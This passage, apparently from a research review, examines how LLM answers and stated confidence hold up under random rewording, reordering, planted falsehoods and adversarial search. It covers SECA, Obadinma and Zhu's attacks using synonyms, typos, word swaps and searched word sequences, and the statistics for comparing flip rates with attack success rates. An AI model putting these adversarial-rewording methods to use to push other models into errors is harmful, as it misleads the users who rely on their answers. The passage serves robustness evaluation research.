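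The experiment also lacks a clean measure of background noise. Paruchuri and colleagues instead counted how often a model gave at least two different answers during the first three turns. The rate ranged from 44.7% of conversations for Claude Opus 4.7 to 68.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But each turn added evidence, so a doctor might have changed the answer too.

### Stated confidence under rewording and attack

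Models' stated confidence seems fairly stable when researchers reword a prompt without searching for harmful wordings. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average robustness score of 0.986 for rewording the request for an answer and 0.913 for rewording the request for a confidence level. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less robust, especially when they had to choose from a list of phrases instead of giving a number. High robustness doesn't make the stated confidence informative, since a model that reported 95% confidence in everything would be perfectly robust.

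This stability becomes a drawback under adversarial attack. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, first used an existing set of adversarial sentences from a sentiment test. The sentences lowered accuracy, but stated confidence fell by at most 5%, so a user relying on it would have had almost no warning that the model was making more mistakes.

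They then searched for changes that lowered the stated confidence itself, using synonyms, typos, swapped words and deleted words. The table shows two of the attacks on questions. The first row averages results for Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo over three datasets and four ways of asking the models for their confidence.

| Model | Attack | Average fall in confidence | Right answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
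| Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Replacing, swapping or deleting words | 7.6 points | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o | Replacing, swapping or deleting words | 4.8 points | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | Synonyms and typing errors | 6.6 points | 25.0% |

Answers changed far more than average confidence did, although the search targeted confidence. The size of the effect is uncertain because a similarity limit is a weak check of meaning, and deleting a word can change the question. The paper's most striking figure, a change in up to 100% of right answers, also comes partly from very small groups. In one such test on 200 questions, the published percentages imply that only seven answers were initially right.

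Stated confidence has some value as a warning. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested how models respond when a user argues against their answers over several turns. Models were more likely to abandon answers that they had initially given lower confidence, and their confidence fell before they changed their answers. But asking models to state their confidence also made their answers less resistant to persuasion in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, so the measurement can affect the result.

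### Average cases and worst cases

A random test estimates how often ordinary versions of a prompt fail, while a search looks for the worst version it can find.

Suppose each version of a question independently has a 2% chance of producing an error. The chance of at least one error in K versions is then 1 − 0.98ᴷ, which is 11% for six versions, 45% for thirty and 99.6% for 270, the most that SECA tries per question. A guided search can find an error sooner than this formula suggests, because it builds on the most harmful wordings found so far.

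The formula also shows that a short test proves little about one question. A question that failed 39% of the time would still pass six independent versions about 5% of the time, and one that failed 9.5% of the time would pass thirty about as often. Testers can estimate the average failure rate across questions much more easily, because they can spread the versions over many questions. If they randomly reword each of 1,000 questions once and 20 fail, the average failure rate is about 2%, with a margin of error of roughly 0.9 percentage points.

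Testing more wordings of a question makes a model look better if one right answer is enough. Faghih and colleagues call a question within a model's "maximum capability" if at least one wording produces the right answer, and in some cases this adds about 30 percentage points to accuracy. They interpret the gain as knowledge that the model fails to retrieve reliably. But part of the gain may be luck, because a model with a 10% chance of being right on each wording would get at least one of six right 47% of the time.

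In one experiment, Obadinma and Zhu added either random words or a sequence of words found by a search to the instructions given to Llama 3 8B. The random words lowered average confidence by only 0.3 points but changed 45.2% of the right answers. The searched words lowered average confidence by 10.3 points and changed 55.9% of the right answers.

#### Why the rates are not comparable

A flip rate and an attack success rate can differ even when they are calculated from the same answers. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 questions, each with one correct answer, and presents each question in six orders. The model is right every time on 60 questions and gives the same wrong answer every time on 25. Its answer changes on the other 15, 10 of which it answered correctly in the original order.

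The flip rate is 15%, because 15 questions had more than one answer. The share of questions with at least one wrong answer is 40%, because it adds the 25 persistent errors to these 15. If an attacker starts only with the 70 questions that the model got right, the model later gets 10 of them wrong, so the attack's success rate is 14%.

FACET-PROBE counts changes in a model's answers across six random orders, including changes from wrong to right, whereas SECA counts errors in up to 30 answers to a single searched wording. If FACET-PROBE reported 15% for one model and SECA reported 30% for another, those figures would not show which model is more reliable. To compare random and searched rewordings, a tester would have to use the same model, questions, number of versions and definition of failure.

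#### What a failure or a pass means

| | Random reordering | Adversarial rewording | Planted falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a failure shows | The answer depends on an arbitrary order, so at least one answer is wrong if only one can be right | At least one wording with the same meaning leads to an error | The model relied on a false detail in the prompt |
| What a pass shows | The answer was stable across these orders | This search found no harmful wording within its limits | The model corrected or ignored this falsehood in this prompt |
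| What the test misses | Persistent errors and rare harmful orders | How common harmful wordings are | Errors that need no false detail, and wrongly rejecting true ones |
| What the tester must rule out | Answers that change without reordering | A change in the question's meaning | A conflict policy that tells the model to accept the prompt |

A planted falsehood can also lead to a wrong answer that repetition doesn't expose, as the 2025 Mount Sinai study suggests.

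### Overturning a confident answer

A model can answer a question correctly, confidently and consistently in ordinary use and still get it wrong when the question is reworded. In the SECA tests by Liang and colleagues, rewording raised the share of questions on which GPT-4o mini hallucinated at least once in 30 attempts from 1.3% to 27.6%. At least 26% of the questions therefore produced no hallucinations in 30 attempts with their original wording, but at least one after SECA reworded them.

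Some of those rewordings probably changed the question's meaning. If the share of invalid ones matches what human annotators found for SECA, the figure falls to between 18% and 20%, but a change of wording could still overturn many confident answers.

The log probability of the wrong letter rose most in the models that had given it the lowest probability, and GPT-4o mini had the largest increase. This doesn't mean that confident models are the easiest to mislead, because log probability measures relative change. A rise from 0.001% to 1% is a thousandfold increase, but the model would still almost never choose the wrong letter. A rise from 30% to 60% only doubles the probability but can change the answer.

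Thirty matching answers to one wording of a question are good evidence about that wording but much weaker evidence about others. GPT-4o mini answered the original questions correctly, so finding a rewording that makes it fail doesn't show that it was wrong, or even unsure, on the original wording.
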